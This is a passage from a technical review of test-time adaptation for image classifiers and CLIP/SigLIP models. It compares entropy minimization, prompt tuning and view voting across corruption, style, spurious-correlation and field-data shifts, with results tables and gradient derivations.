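They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, which they had chosen for their complete method. Crowding can't be the only cause of this collapse. On brightened images the embeddings are fairly well spread (U = 0.60) and the frozen model gets 54.9% right, yet entropy minimization alone reduced accuracy to 0.7%. Large updates to flexible parameters seem a likelier cause there. Updating normalization parameters with Tent did much less damage in Döbler and colleagues' shuffled streams, where it raised ViT-B/16's error by only 1.6 points.

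The proposed remedy, UnInfo, combines three changes:

1. It adds the logarithm of U, computed within each batch, to the loss, so that the encoder has to spread the images out.
2. It weights entropy by w and uniformity by 1/w, where w = exp(I − 3) and I is the entropy of the batch's average prediction minus the average entropy of its single predictions. When the predictions are uncertain or all alike, I is small and uniformity gets priority. Once they are confident and varied, entropy takes over.
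3. It keeps a slowly changing average of the adapters as a teacher. The teacher makes the final predictions, and an extra loss holds the adapting model close to it.

An ablation separates their effects on ImageNet-C:

| Objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 23.1% |
| Entropy alone | 0.2% |
| Entropy and teacher | 25.5% |
| Entropy, teacher and uniformity | 26.1% |
| Full method, with balancing | 27.1% |
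| Mutual information alone | 0.9% |
| Mutual information and teacher | 26.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the teacher. Uniformity and balancing together add 1.6 points, and the mutual-information objective, which rewards confident but varied predictions, does nearly as well without a uniformity term. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that uniformity alone probably isn't responsible for the improvement. They tuned the method on four of the 15 test corruptions, but it also improved accuracy on a separate set of ten corruptions, from 32.1% to 36.1%.

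Updating the encoder cannot restore the parts of an image that heavy noise has destroyed. Spreading embeddings apart only helps if the image still contains information that the frozen encoder fails to pass on. UnInfo's gains are consistent with this limit, growing from 2.7 points at severity 1 to 5.0 at severity 4, then falling to 4.0 at severity 5. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, UnInfo reached only 7.6%, with large differences between runs.

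UnInfo gained 0.9 points on clean images, so users could leave it on for this model without knowing whether the next images will be corrupted. The results of Döbler and colleagues don't show the same for Tent. On corrupted images, updating the image encoder is still useful despite CLIP's pretraining, but entropy minimization needs a second objective or a strong constraint to stay close to the original model to keep it from doing damage.

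## Do prompt tuning and voting over augmented views help CLIP and SigLIP more?

Updating CLIP's image encoder with Tent barely changes its accuracy on natural shifts. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) also minimizes entropy, but it changes the text prompt separately for each image, using many altered copies of that image. On the same four natural shifts, TPT raises the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 CLIP by 3.6 points on average. ZERO, a later method, also uses altered copies but takes no gradient step, and it gains about 5 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the altered copies, and entropy is more useful for choosing among them than as something to minimize.

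### How TPT tunes a prompt

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) introduced TPT in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. TPT takes 63 random crops of the image and resizes them to full size. With the original, that makes 64 views.
2. CLIP classifies every view using the prompt "a photo of a" plus each class name, which gives a distribution pᵢ for view i.
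3. A confidence filter keeps the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six of them. A crop that misses the object should usually give an uncertain prediction and drop out.
4. TPT averages the m remaining predictions, p̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ, and computes the entropy H(p̄).
5. Backpropagation through the text encoder gives the gradient of H(p̄) with respect to the four vectors that represent "a photo of a". One optimizer step with a learning rate of 0.005 changes those vectors. Both encoders and the class names stay fixed.
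6. CLIP classifies the original image with the new prompt. TPT then restores the old prompt for the next image.

Apart from the filter, this is MEMO's objective applied to a prompt. Shu and colleagues chose to tune the prompt because doing so doesn't change the pretrained image features. When they tuned different parts of a CLIP ResNet-50 without the filter, tuning the prompt gave the largest gain and tuning the image encoder gave the smallest.

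With ViT-B/16, TPT raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.8% on ImageNet-A, and by 2 to 3 points on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Averaging 80 hand-written templates takes less compute. It raised mean accuracy over the four sets by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for TPT, and beat TPT on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

### ZERO replaces the gradient with a vote

Farina and colleagues proposed ZERO in 2024. Like TPT, it creates augmented views of an image and filters them by confidence, but it then takes a majority vote over the remaining views' top classes. The name refers to a softmax temperature of zero, which turns each prediction into a single vote, so a view with 99% confidence counts no more than one with 60%. This equal weighting matters because cropping tends to make CLIP overconfident.

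They argue that a gradient step that lowers H(p̄) mostly strengthens whichever class already leads in the average p̄, so it rarely changes the top class. A method that takes its prediction from the views can therefore skip the step.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, give a further reason for the step to be weak. For view j and the logit zⱼₖ of class k, the gradient is

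∂H(p̄)/∂zⱼₖ = −(1/m) pⱼₖ (log p̄ₖ − Σ_c pⱼ_c log p̄_c)

If all of view j's probability is on one class, the bracketed term is zero for that class and pⱼₖ is zero for every other class, so the view contributes nothing to the update. The filter keeps the most confident views, which have the least influence on the update.

They also measured each stage on ImageNet-A with the other stages fixed. Selecting views by entropy added 18.94 points, averaging them added 2.13, and the gradient step changed accuracy by −0.03, which was indistinguishable from no update in a paired test. The 18.94-point gain is relative to unfiltered views, not the frozen model. Filtered views reach 59.6%, so accuracy without the filter would be about 41%, below the frozen model's 48% on whole images. Random crops therefore reduce accuracy on average here, and they help only after filtering.

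These measurements come from a rebuilt pipeline, not from the TPT or ZERO code. Sukumar and Thayasiyam take the prediction averaged over the views as the answer, whereas TPT classifies the original image. In TPT, the other views can affect the answer only through the gradient step, and without that step TPT is just the frozen model. The result of −0.03 therefore means that the step adds nothing to a prediction that already combines the views, but not that it does nothing in TPT itself.

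Attacked images make the distinction visible. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, added small perturbations that make the frozen ViT-B/16 misclassify nearly everything. Average accuracy over ten specialized datasets was 1.8% for the frozen model, 1.9% for TPT and 37.7% for ZERO. TPT still classifies the attacked original, and a new prompt doesn't repair its embedding. ZERO can rely on altered views in which the perturbation no longer works. (The attack targeted frozen CLIP, so these numbers don't show how well ZERO would resist an attack designed for it.)

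### More steps, more views or a better filter

Huang and colleagues varied TPT's settings one at a time on ImageNet-A, where their frozen ViT-B/16 gets 47.9%. Their default settings are AugMix views and one step.

| Change to TPT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% of views instead of all | 49.1% | 52.0% |
| Take 20 steps instead of 1 | 52.0% | 56.1% |
| Use plain crops instead of AugMix | 52.0% | 53.8% |
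| Raise the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05 | 52.0% | 47.4% |

Running 20 steps on the whole test set took 23,943 seconds, about 15 times as long as the 1,546 seconds for one step, and accuracy had levelled off by step 15. Increasing the number of views raised accuracy by 3.8 points with a single step.

Huang and colleagues conclude that evidence from the test images matters much more than optimization. This slightly overstates the difference for TPT, where extra steps helped about as much as extra views. The conclusion better fits TPS, which keeps the prompt fixed and learns a small shift for each class's text embedding. TPS gained 7.5 points from more views and 7.7 from the filter, but only 0.7 from 19 additional steps.

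In the same benchmark, TPT scores 56.11% on ImageNet-A after 20 steps, and ZERO scores 56.08% without any gradient. The match could be a coincidence, because ZERO keeps 30% of the views there and TPT keeps 10%. But similar scores would be expected if each TPT step moves the prediction for the original image closer to the class that the views already favour, since ZERO selects that class directly by voting.

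Sheng and colleagues found that another gradient method, TTL, performed about as well as voting. TTL trains small LoRA adapters in the image encoder to minimize a weighted entropy over the views. With ViT-B/16, it averaged 62.47% on the four natural shifts, while the voting method ZERO averaged 62.48%. So entropy minimization can match voting, but neither comparison shows it doing better.

The views contain far more information than either approach extracts. Sukumar and Thayasiyam studied images that the averaged prediction got wrong but at least one view got right, which made up 49% to 73% of all errors. On those images, entropy ranked correct views above incorrect ones no better than chance. Choosing views by entropy got 20.2% of the images right, compared with 17.2% for choosing at random and 84.0% for choosing with the true labels. The last figure is an upper limit, since some of the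 64 views will be right by luck, but it shows how much accuracy depends on the selection rule.

Ranking views by how much of the image they cover, as well as by entropy, raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2% with no extra computation. It added only 0.3 points on ImageNet-A, and the two researchers have no explanation for why this ranking helps.

### What happens without the reset

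Resetting after every image protects TPT from collapse. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset on ImageNet-A, accuracy fell from 50.6% over the first 500 images to 17.4% over the third 500 and about 3% at the end.

They then repeated the run using only views that CLIP had classified correctly according to the labels. The objective was still entropy, but accuracy now stayed between 59% and 67%. It also remained stable when they swapped a fifth of the correct views for incorrect ones, but fell below 2% within 1,000 images when they swapped half. Using the labels inflates these accuracies, so they aren't achievable in practice. Still, the contrast supports the idea that better predictions make better training signals. Entropy minimization updates to CLIP can accumulate over thousands of images if most of the views are classified correctly.

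### Extra views don't help with noise

On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, TPT leaves the accuracy of ViT-B/16 almost unchanged, at 25.55% compared with 25.51% for the frozen model. ZERO lowers it to 22.95%. Huang and colleagues' results for individual corruptions show that TPT's average hides two opposite effects:

| Corruption | Frozen | TPT | ZERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 13.3% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
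| Shot noise | 14.2% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Impulse noise | 13.5% | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Motion blur | 24.5% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Brightness | 55.6% | 56.3% | 52.9% |
| Low contrast | 17.1% | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Pixelation | 33.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |

TPT helps on all 12 non-noise corruptions, by 1.1 points on average, but loses about 4 points on each of the three noise types. ZERO helps only on contrast, pixelation and elastic distortion.

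A crop of a noisy image is still noisy, so extra views don't show the object more clearly. Keeping only the most confident views may even make the prediction worse, because CLIP maps noisy images to similar embeddings. If those views all favor the same few wrong classes, a vote will usually choose one of them. TPT loses less accuracy, probably because it takes only one small step away from the frozen model's prediction.

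The normalization updates from the previous section do better here. In this benchmark, DeYO, which updates normalization parameters, reaches 35.0% on ImageNet-C but gains less than a point on natural shifts.

### SigLIP as a stronger backbone

Like CLIP, SigLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, but it was trained with a sigmoid loss to judge whether each image-caption pair matches, without comparing all the captions in a batch. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, frozen SigLIP is about 10 points more accurate than frozen CLIP on both natural shifts and specialized datasets, so it is a useful test of how much a better backbone can still gain from prompt tuning and voting.

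Sheng and colleagues tested both models in their benchmark, TTA-VLM, with one prompt template and the same AugMix procedure. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ten specialized datasets cover subjects such as pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images.

| Test set | CLIP, frozen | TPT | ZERO | SigLIP, frozen | TPT | ZERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.84 | 63.38 | 64.16 | 68.43 | 69.25 | 70.97 |
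| ImageNet-A | 47.80 | 54.75 | 59.77 | 45.05 | 46.73 | 61.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.99 | 77.13 | 77.38 | 89.30 | 89.86 | 90.48 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15 | 47.92 | 48.59 | 66.57 | 67.09 | 66.48 |
| Average of these four | 57.20 | 60.80 | 62.48 | 67.34 | 68.23 | 72.44 |
| Average of ten specialized datasets | 63.71 | 64.85 | 63.92 | 73.89 | 74.12 | 71.41 |

On the natural shifts, TPT's gain drops from 3.6 points with CLIP to 0.9 with SigLIP, while ZERO's stays at about 5. TPT removes 8% of CLIP's errors and 3% of SigLIP's. ZERO removes 12% of CLIP's errors and 16% of SigLIP's, so in relative terms it helps the stronger backbone more.

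But over 80% of ZERO's gain on SigLIP comes from ImageNet-A, the only one of the four sets where frozen SigLIP does worse than frozen CLIP. On the other three, ZERO removes 8% of CLIP's errors but only 5% of SigLIP's, and on sketches it helps CLIP but not SigLIP. So extra views help less on most natural shifts as the backbone improves, with ImageNet-A as a large exception.

With SigLIP on ImageNet-A, ZERO gains 16.8 points from the augmented views and TPT gains 1.7, so TPT's small gain isn't due to a lack of information in the views. Sheng and colleagues kept each method's recommended settings, so TPT used a learning rate chosen for CLIP. One step at that rate may change SigLIP's predictions too little, a problem ZERO avoids because it has no learning rate. Running TPT on SigLIP with a higher learning rate or more steps would test this.

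On the specialized datasets, all eight single-image methods in the benchmark beat frozen CLIP on average, but only TPT beats frozen SigLIP, by 0.2 points. ZERO lowers SigLIP's average accuracy by 2.5 points, mainly because accuracy drops from 41.3% to 24.5% on the satellite images of EuroSAT and from 40.7% to 34.1% on aircraft. The average drop over the other eight datasets is less than 0.2 points. Tent's largest success with CLIP was on EuroSAT, so voting can hurt on a dataset where updating the encoder helps. Voting may do badly on EuroSAT because a satellite image has no single object for a crop to enlarge.

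RLCF, which uses a CLIP model to score candidate answers, hurts SigLIP the most. It lowers average accuracy from 73.9% to 68.9% on the specialized datasets and from 67.3% to 62.9% on the natural shifts. This is probably because the weaker CLIP model's scores steer SigLIP toward wrong answers.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that current methods generalize poorly beyond CLIP, which is a fair summary for the specialized datasets but not for ZERO on ImageNet-A. They tested the original SigLIP at one size, so their results don't show what its successor, SigLIP 2, would gain.

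### CLIP models that already had extra training

Tuning CLIP on labelled images before deployment can also give a better starting point. CoOp learns the prompt vectors from 16 labelled ImageNet images per class. MaPLe learns prompts for both encoders. TPT can start from these learned prompts instead of "a photo of a".

Sheng and colleagues tested such models on the specialized datasets and report that tuning and test-time adaptation combine poorly. TPT raised the accuracy of a MaPLe-tuned ViT-B/16 from 64.63% to 65.29%, a gain of 0.66 points, compared with 1.14 points on plain CLIP. On a ResNet-50, TPT added 0.9 points after CoOp tuning and 2.0 points without it. ZERO slightly lowered accuracy after either kind of tuning.

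EuroSAT again accounts for much of the difference on MaPLe. Without EuroSAT, TPT adds 1.0 points to MaPLe and 1.2 to plain CLIP, and ZERO adds 0.6 to MaPLe.

On natural shifts, Shu and colleagues found that TPT's gain didn't shrink after CoOp. With ViT-B/16, CoOp raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 59.3%, and TPT then raised it to 62.8%, the same 3.6-point gain as on plain CLIP. Huang and colleagues, using a ResNet-50, found that TPT's gain fell from 2.0 points to 1.3 after CoOp. They used AugMix views and a different optimizer, so it's unclear how much the gains from CoOp and TPT overlap. In both studies, though, tuning the prompt on each test image still helped after CoOp had tuned it on ImageNet.

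TPT also lowers accuracy less under noise when it starts from a better prompt. On Gaussian noise, it reduced accuracy from 16.3% to 15.7% after CoOp, compared with a drop from 13.3% to 8.9% without CoOp.

TeCoA tunes the image encoder on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images, which makes it robust only to small malicious changes. On the specialized datasets, Sheng and colleagues found that five of the six single-image methods they report made a TeCoA ResNet-50 worse. TPT lowered its average accuracy from 36.2% to 36.0%, and ZERO lowered it to 34.5%. The model still had room to improve, as it is far weaker on these datasets than the plain CLIP ResNet-50, which gets 55.8%. Different views of one image evidently didn't supply what it lacked, but ECALP, which leaves the network unchanged and shares information between test images, raised the TeCoA model's accuracy to 41.2%.

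### The cost to calibration

TPT's higher accuracy comes with less trustworthy confidence. Sheng and colleagues measured expected calibration error on a CLIP ResNet-50:

| Method | Specialized datasets | ImageNet and four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| TPT | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| C-TPT | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| TPS | 21.2 | 36.5 |

C-TPT adds a term that spreads the class text embeddings further apart, which avoids much of the damage but also reduces the accuracy gain. With ViT-B/16, it gained 2.1 points on the natural shifts, compared with 3.6 for TPT. Sheng and colleagues left ZERO out of the comparison because it outputs a class without a confidence. They didn't repeat the measurement on ViT-B/16 or SigLIP, so it isn't clear whether a stronger backbone would lose less.

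Adaptation also makes it slightly harder to detect objects that belong to none of the listed classes. Sheng and colleagues removed half the class names from each specialized dataset and tested whether low confidence identified the images whose class was missing. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the frozen model scored 66.2, TPT 64.6 and ZERO 63.6.

It is possible to undo the extra confidence without undoing the adaptation. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes comparing each adapted prediction with the frozen model's prediction for the same image. If the adapted one has lower entropy, the method divides its logits by the smallest temperature T ≥ 1 that satisfies

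H(softmax(z/T)) = H(p_frozen)

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy gain stay the same. TPT needs low entropy only while updating the prompt, and the final prediction can have higher entropy.

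## Which distribution shifts leave a strong backbone something to gain?

TPT makes CLIP more accurate on drawings and less accurate on noisy photographs, so the gain depends on the distribution shift as well as the backbone. The gain from Tent-style adaptation depends even more on the shift, because every image in the stream shares the same normalization scale γ and offset β. Adjusting them can only correct a change that many of the images have in common.

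Strong backbones still gain from adapting to corruptions and many changes of style, but they gain little on naturally hard photographs and nothing on a new sample of ordinary ones.

### Corruptions

If fog lowers the contrast of every image, the activations in many channels shrink, and a larger γ can restore them. Noise may instead increase activations in channels that respond to fine texture, and a smaller γ can reduce them. Either correction works only if the network still extracts useful features from the corrupted images. Schneider and colleagues argue that it mostly does on ImageNet-C, since new means and variances alone recover so much accuracy.

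Measurements of the network's features support this. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares each class's average feature vector on clean images with its average under Gaussian noise, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.69 in the frozen networks, 0.988 after re-estimating the statistics, and 0.990 after Tent. The similarity between the feature covariances also rose, from 0.75 to 0.97. After adaptation, the features of noisy images differed from those of clean images mainly in overall scale, a much simpler difference than the one in the pixels.

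In these convolutional networks with batch normalization, nearly all of that alignment comes from re-estimation. It's an open question whether gradient steps alone produce the same alignment in a ViT.

### Changes of style

A drawing lacks the colours and textures of a photograph but keeps much of the object's shape. A shared correction could turn down the channels that respond to texture and turn up those that respond to outlines. It can't add missing features, so the network must already have learned useful outline features.

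Rusak minimized entropy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A with settings chosen on ImageNet-C's development corruptions. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Test set | Backbone | Frozen | After entropy minimization | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 63.8 | 56.1 | 7.7 | 12% |
| ImageNet-R | EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 23.5 | 19.7 | 3.8 | 16% |
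| ImageNet-A | EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 16.5 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 6% |

On ImageNet-R, the stronger model, EfficientNet-L2, gains less than ResNet-50 in absolute terms but more in relative terms. Robust pseudo-labelling widens this relative difference, removing 15% of ResNet-50's errors and 26% of EfficientNet-L2's. On ImageNet-C, adaptation helped the plain ResNet-50 more in relative terms, cutting its mCE by a third and EfficientNet-L2's by a fifth.

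About half of ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-R comes from re-estimating the batch-norm statistics rather than from minimizing entropy. Schneider and colleagues lowered its error from 63.8% to 59.9% by re-estimation alone, which leaves 3.8 points for the gradient steps, or 6% of the remaining errors. If EfficientNet-L2 kept its original statistics on ImageNet-R, as it did on ImageNet-C, its whole 16% reduction in errors comes from gradient steps. Two networks that differ in nearly everything can't establish a trend, but there is no sign in these results that entropy minimization becomes redundant on renditions.

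Models trained with robust augmentation also benefit from re-estimating batch-normalization statistics. On ImageNet-R, re-estimation lowered the error of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.2% to 48.9%, and the error of a ResNeXt-101 trained the same way from 47.9% to 44.0%. Both are relative reductions of about 8%, compared with 6% for the plain ResNet-50, which improved only when re-estimation used more than 32 images.

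ImageNet-R mixes paintings, toys and embroidery, so the images don't need to share a style for adaptation to help. Perhaps it is enough that most lack the textures of natural photographs.

### ImageNet-D, one style at a time

Rusak built ImageNet-D from DomainNet to see which styles adaptation can handle. DomainNet's images fall into six groups: real photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and Quickdraw doodles. ImageNet has counterparts for 164 of DomainNet's 345 classes. Rusak matched the classes by name and then corrected errors by hand, such as "hot dog" ending up under "dog". Some DomainNet classes correspond to many ImageNet classes, so any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes counts as correct for a picture of a bird.

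The next table shows error rates before and after entropy minimization, again with the settings from the corruptions.

| Domain | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40.1 → 38.4 | 39.2 → 38.1 | 29.2 → 28.7 |
| Painting | 65.1 → 59.2 | 58.7 → 54.7 | 42.7 → 41.7 |
| Clipart | 76.0 → 65.1 | 68.4 → 58.4 | 45.0 → 39.8 |
| Sketch | 82.0 → 75.8 | 75.2 → 63.6 | 56.4 → 48.0 |
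| Infograph | 89.6 → 85.8 | 88.1 → 84.3 | 77.9 → 91.3 |
| Quickdraw | 99.2 → 98.5 | 98.2 → 98.5 | 98.4 → 99.4 |

Adaptation helps the strongest model, EfficientNet-L2, substantially on clip art and sketches, where it removes 12% and 15% of the model's errors. These reductions are close to the model's relative gain on corruptions. On paintings and real photographs, adaptation removes only about 2% of errors. Error rises on infographics, which offsets nearly all of these gains, so the average over the six domains falls only from 58.3% to 58.2%.

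Adaptation does little to help any of the three models on Quickdraw, a set of crude doodles. All three start with at least 98% error, so there are few correct predictions to reinforce.

The result on infographics is harder to explain. Rusak suggests that EfficientNet-L2 starts with such a high error that its own labels are too poor to learn from, but both ResNet-50s start with a higher error and still gain about 4 points. EfficientNet-L2 also adapted in batches of 8, where ResNet-50 used 128, and apparently kept its old statistics. Any of these differences could matter. The result does show that the better frozen model is not always the safer one to adapt.

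The plain ResNet-50's mistakes suggest how adaptation can go wrong here. It often classifies clip art and paintings as "comic book", infographics as "website" and sketches as "envelope". These answers are reasonable in a sense, but they name the kind of picture instead of the object in it. On infographics and doodles, about three quarters of its predictions are classes that don't occur in ImageNet-D. Collapse usually starts when a model gives the same wrong answer for many images.

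The gain is also divided differently between re-estimated statistics and gradient steps than on ImageNet-C. There, robust augmentation cut the contribution of the gradient steps to about a quarter on ResNet-50. On clip art, paintings and sketches, the gradient steps lower the error by 4.0 points on average for both the plain and the robust ResNet-50. The figures with re-estimated statistics come from the same paper, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for ImageNet-C. DeepAugment and AugMix evidently provide much of the same benefit as entropy minimization on corruptions but not on artwork, even though they improve the frozen network on both.

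### Naturally hard photographs

Images in ImageNet-A are hard for different reasons, such as a tiny object, a misleading background, or an object that looks like something else. A larger γ in some channel may help with one image and hurt with the next, so the updates partly cancel. The 6% relative gain for EfficientNet-L2, about 75 more correct answers in 7,500, is consistent with this.

ResNet-50's result on ImageNet-A can't be used to judge the method, because the set contains only photographs that ResNet-50 models got wrong. The frozen network therefore starts at 0% accuracy, and every label it gives itself is wrong at first, so any change to its predictions could only raise the accuracy. Robust pseudo-labelling raised it to 0.13%, while guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. EfficientNet-L2 is the useful test because it wasn't used to select the photographs. Re-estimating statistics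 also fails on ImageNet-A, where Schneider and colleagues report that the error stays above 99%.

ObjectNet is a fairer example of hard photographs, because no classifier was used to select them. It shows everyday objects in unusual poses and places, and 109 of its 313 classes match ImageNet's. Re-estimation lowered a plain ResNet-50's error only from 78.2% to 76.0%, and only with fairly large batches. A frozen ResNet-50 with group normalization had an error of 70.8%, so training with a different normalization layer reduced error more than re-estimation at test time did. On ImageNet-R, the adapted network did better, with 59.9% error compared with 61.2% for group normalization. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main problem on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A is the features the networks learned to use.

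They tested only re-estimated statistics on ObjectNet, so entropy minimization could still help there. A control experiment suggests that re-estimation does so little because statistics averaged over many kinds of corruption fit none of them well. When they shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, re-estimation lowered the plain ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Gradient steps may cope better with such a mixture, at least in some backbones. Tent raised ViT-Base's accuracy on mixed corruptions at severity 3 but lowered it at severity 5.

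### A fresh sample of ordinary photographs

ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure, so its images have nearly the same statistics as the training set. As batches grow, accuracy with re-estimated statistics approaches the frozen network's but doesn't exceed it. The drop in accuracy that Nado and colleagues saw on ImageNet-V2 is therefore probably noise from small batches. Tent didn't help a ResNet-50 or CLIP on this dataset either.

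Networks make more mistakes on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test set, but these mistakes don't seem to come from a common shift in the features. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that adaptation can help.

ImageNet-D's real photographs are a middle case. A plain ResNet-50 gets 40.1% of them wrong but only 12.1% of ordinary ImageNet images in the same classes, so they differ from ImageNet far more than a fresh sample would. Re-estimation still raised the error by a percentage point, and entropy minimization left it only 1.7 points below the frozen model's.

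### Confidence that rests on the wrong feature

In all these cases, the network tends to be right when it is confident, but this does not always hold. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced DeYO, studies shifts in spurious correlations, where a feature that is not part of the object predicted the label during training.

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test data, the background is uncorrelated with the type of bird. In ColoredMNIST, the correlation reverses at test time. Its two classes are the digits 0–4 and 5–9, and colour matches the class 80% of the time in training but only 10% of the time at test. The table gives accuracy in percent, overall and for the group of images on which the model does worst.

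| Method | Waterbirds (ResNet-50), average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST (ResNet-18), average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 83.16 | 64.90 | 63.40 | 20.05 |
| Tent | 82.95 | 54.14 | 57.06 | 9.80 |
| EATA | 82.38 | 52.38 | 60.81 | 17.98 |
| SAR | 82.60 | 53.41 | 58.37 | 12.36 |
| DeYO | 87.42 | 73.92 | 78.24 | 67.39 |

On Waterbirds, Tent hardly changes average accuracy but lowers worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points. EATA and SAR skip images with high entropy, but this doesn't protect the worst group. Within that group, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy, so the filter keeps the images the model most often misclassifies.

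A linear classifier with two classes, y = ±1, shows the mechanism. Let v(x) be the features of an image and θ·v(x) its logit. An entropy step moves θ in the direction ŷ v(x), where ŷ is the predicted class. The gap between the two classes' average logits then changes in proportion to

ŷ v(x) · (E[v | y = +1] − E[v | y = −1])

with the averages taken over the test data. If this is negative, the update brings the classes closer together, however confident the prediction was. That happens when the prediction rests mainly on a feature whose link with the label has reversed, such as colour in ColoredMNIST.

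The explanation differs slightly for Waterbirds, because its backgrounds are uncorrelated with the label at test time and so contribute about zero to the formula. But a larger weight on the background still improves accuracy for landbirds on land and reduces it for landbirds on water. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while worst-group accuracy falls, as the table shows.

DeYO's remedy is to cut the image into patches, shuffle them into x′, and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

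PLPD = p_ŷ(x) − p_ŷ(x′)

DeYO skips an image if shuffling it makes little difference to the prediction, which suggests that the prediction depended on water or colour rather than the object's shape. This check requires one more forward pass. DeYO still collapsed on a CLIP ViT-B/16 when corrupted images arrived sorted by class, so the check isn't a general safeguard. On Waterbirds, DeYO also used a learning rate five times higher than usual to make up for the many images it discards.

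Both backbones here are ordinary ResNets trained on the biased data. A network pretrained on more varied images might rely less on the background, but these experiments don't test one.

### Field data

WILDS collects datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as data from a new hospital or a later year. Rusak tested three of its tasks in detail. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, in RxRx1 to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, and in FMoW to classify the type of building or land use in a satellite image. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

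| Task | Backbone | Frozen | Statistics re-estimation | Entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | DenseNet-121 | 63.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| RxRx1 | ResNet-50 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| FMoW | DenseNet-121 | 52.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 |

Camelyon17's test images come from a hospital the network hasn't seen, and a change of stain or scanner affects them all in the same way. Most of the gain comes from re-estimation, and the gradient steps then remove 30% of the remaining errors. Some of the gain may come from fixing a fault in the frozen network rather than correcting for the shift, because re-estimation also raised accuracy from 81.4% to 97.8% on held-out images from the training hospitals.

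RxRx1 and FMoW mix images from many laboratory batches or regions. Rusak thinks this mixing is why adaptation fails there, which is consistent with Schneider's results on shuffled corruptions. Running FMoW one region at a time would test this directly. Adaptation also brought no improvement in early trials on two more WILDS tasks, PovertyMap and iWildCam. Rusak chose the settings using labelled images from outside the training domains, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failures.

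None of these networks is a strong backbone. Camelyon17 shows that a uniform real-world shift can leave a lot of room for improvement, but not how much of that room would remain with a large pretrained network.

### Reading a gain measured only on ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is close to the best case for test-time entropy minimization. In the usual protocol, every image in a stream has the same corruption at the same severity, and the object is usually still recognizable. EfficientNet-L2 has a relative gain of 19% on ImageNet-C, 16% on ImageNet-R and 6% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-D, its results range from a 15% gain on sketches to a 17% loss on infographics. A gain on ImageNet-C is therefore good evidence that the method will help when a camera has a dirty lens, but barely any evidence that it will help on a stream of varied, difficult photographs.

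Results on ImageNet-C alone can also understate the benefit of the gradient steps. For a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the steps helped little on ImageNet-C but reduced error on sketches by 5.6 points.

Settings chosen on ImageNet-C seem to carry over to ImageNet-D better than the gains do. Rusak also tried choosing EfficientNet-L2's learning rate for each ImageNet-D domain on the other five. This gave a score of 69.2, worse than the frozen model's 67.2, while the rate chosen on ImageNet-C's development corruptions gave 66.8. The score divides errors by AlexNet's, as mCE does, so lower is better.

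Someone with unlabelled images from the deployment may be able to check the gain directly. Kim and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often pairs of models agree and how accurate the models are on labelled images from the original distribution. For CIFAR-10 networks under Gaussian noise, the estimate was off by 12.0 points before adaptation and by 2.3 after Tent. The method requires several adapted networks, and their tests don't include Waterbirds, where models that all rely on the background could agree and still be wrong.

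## Why would the gain shrink as backbones improve, and why might it not vanish?

The gain tends to shrink as backbones improve because fewer errors remain to correct and higher confidence weakens the entropy gradient. It need not vanish, because adaptation may also break fewer of a better backbone's correct predictions. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, mostly on ResNets. Extending it to large pretrained backbones is largely inference.

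### The gradient fades at high confidence

The entropy gradient that helped explain collapse follows from the softmax, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Raising one logit raises that class's probability and lowers the others:

∂pⱼ/∂zₖ = pⱼ(δⱼₖ − pₖ)

where δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

∂H/∂zₖ = −Σⱼ (log pⱼ + 1) pⱼ(δⱼₖ − pₖ)

= −pₖ(log pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1)

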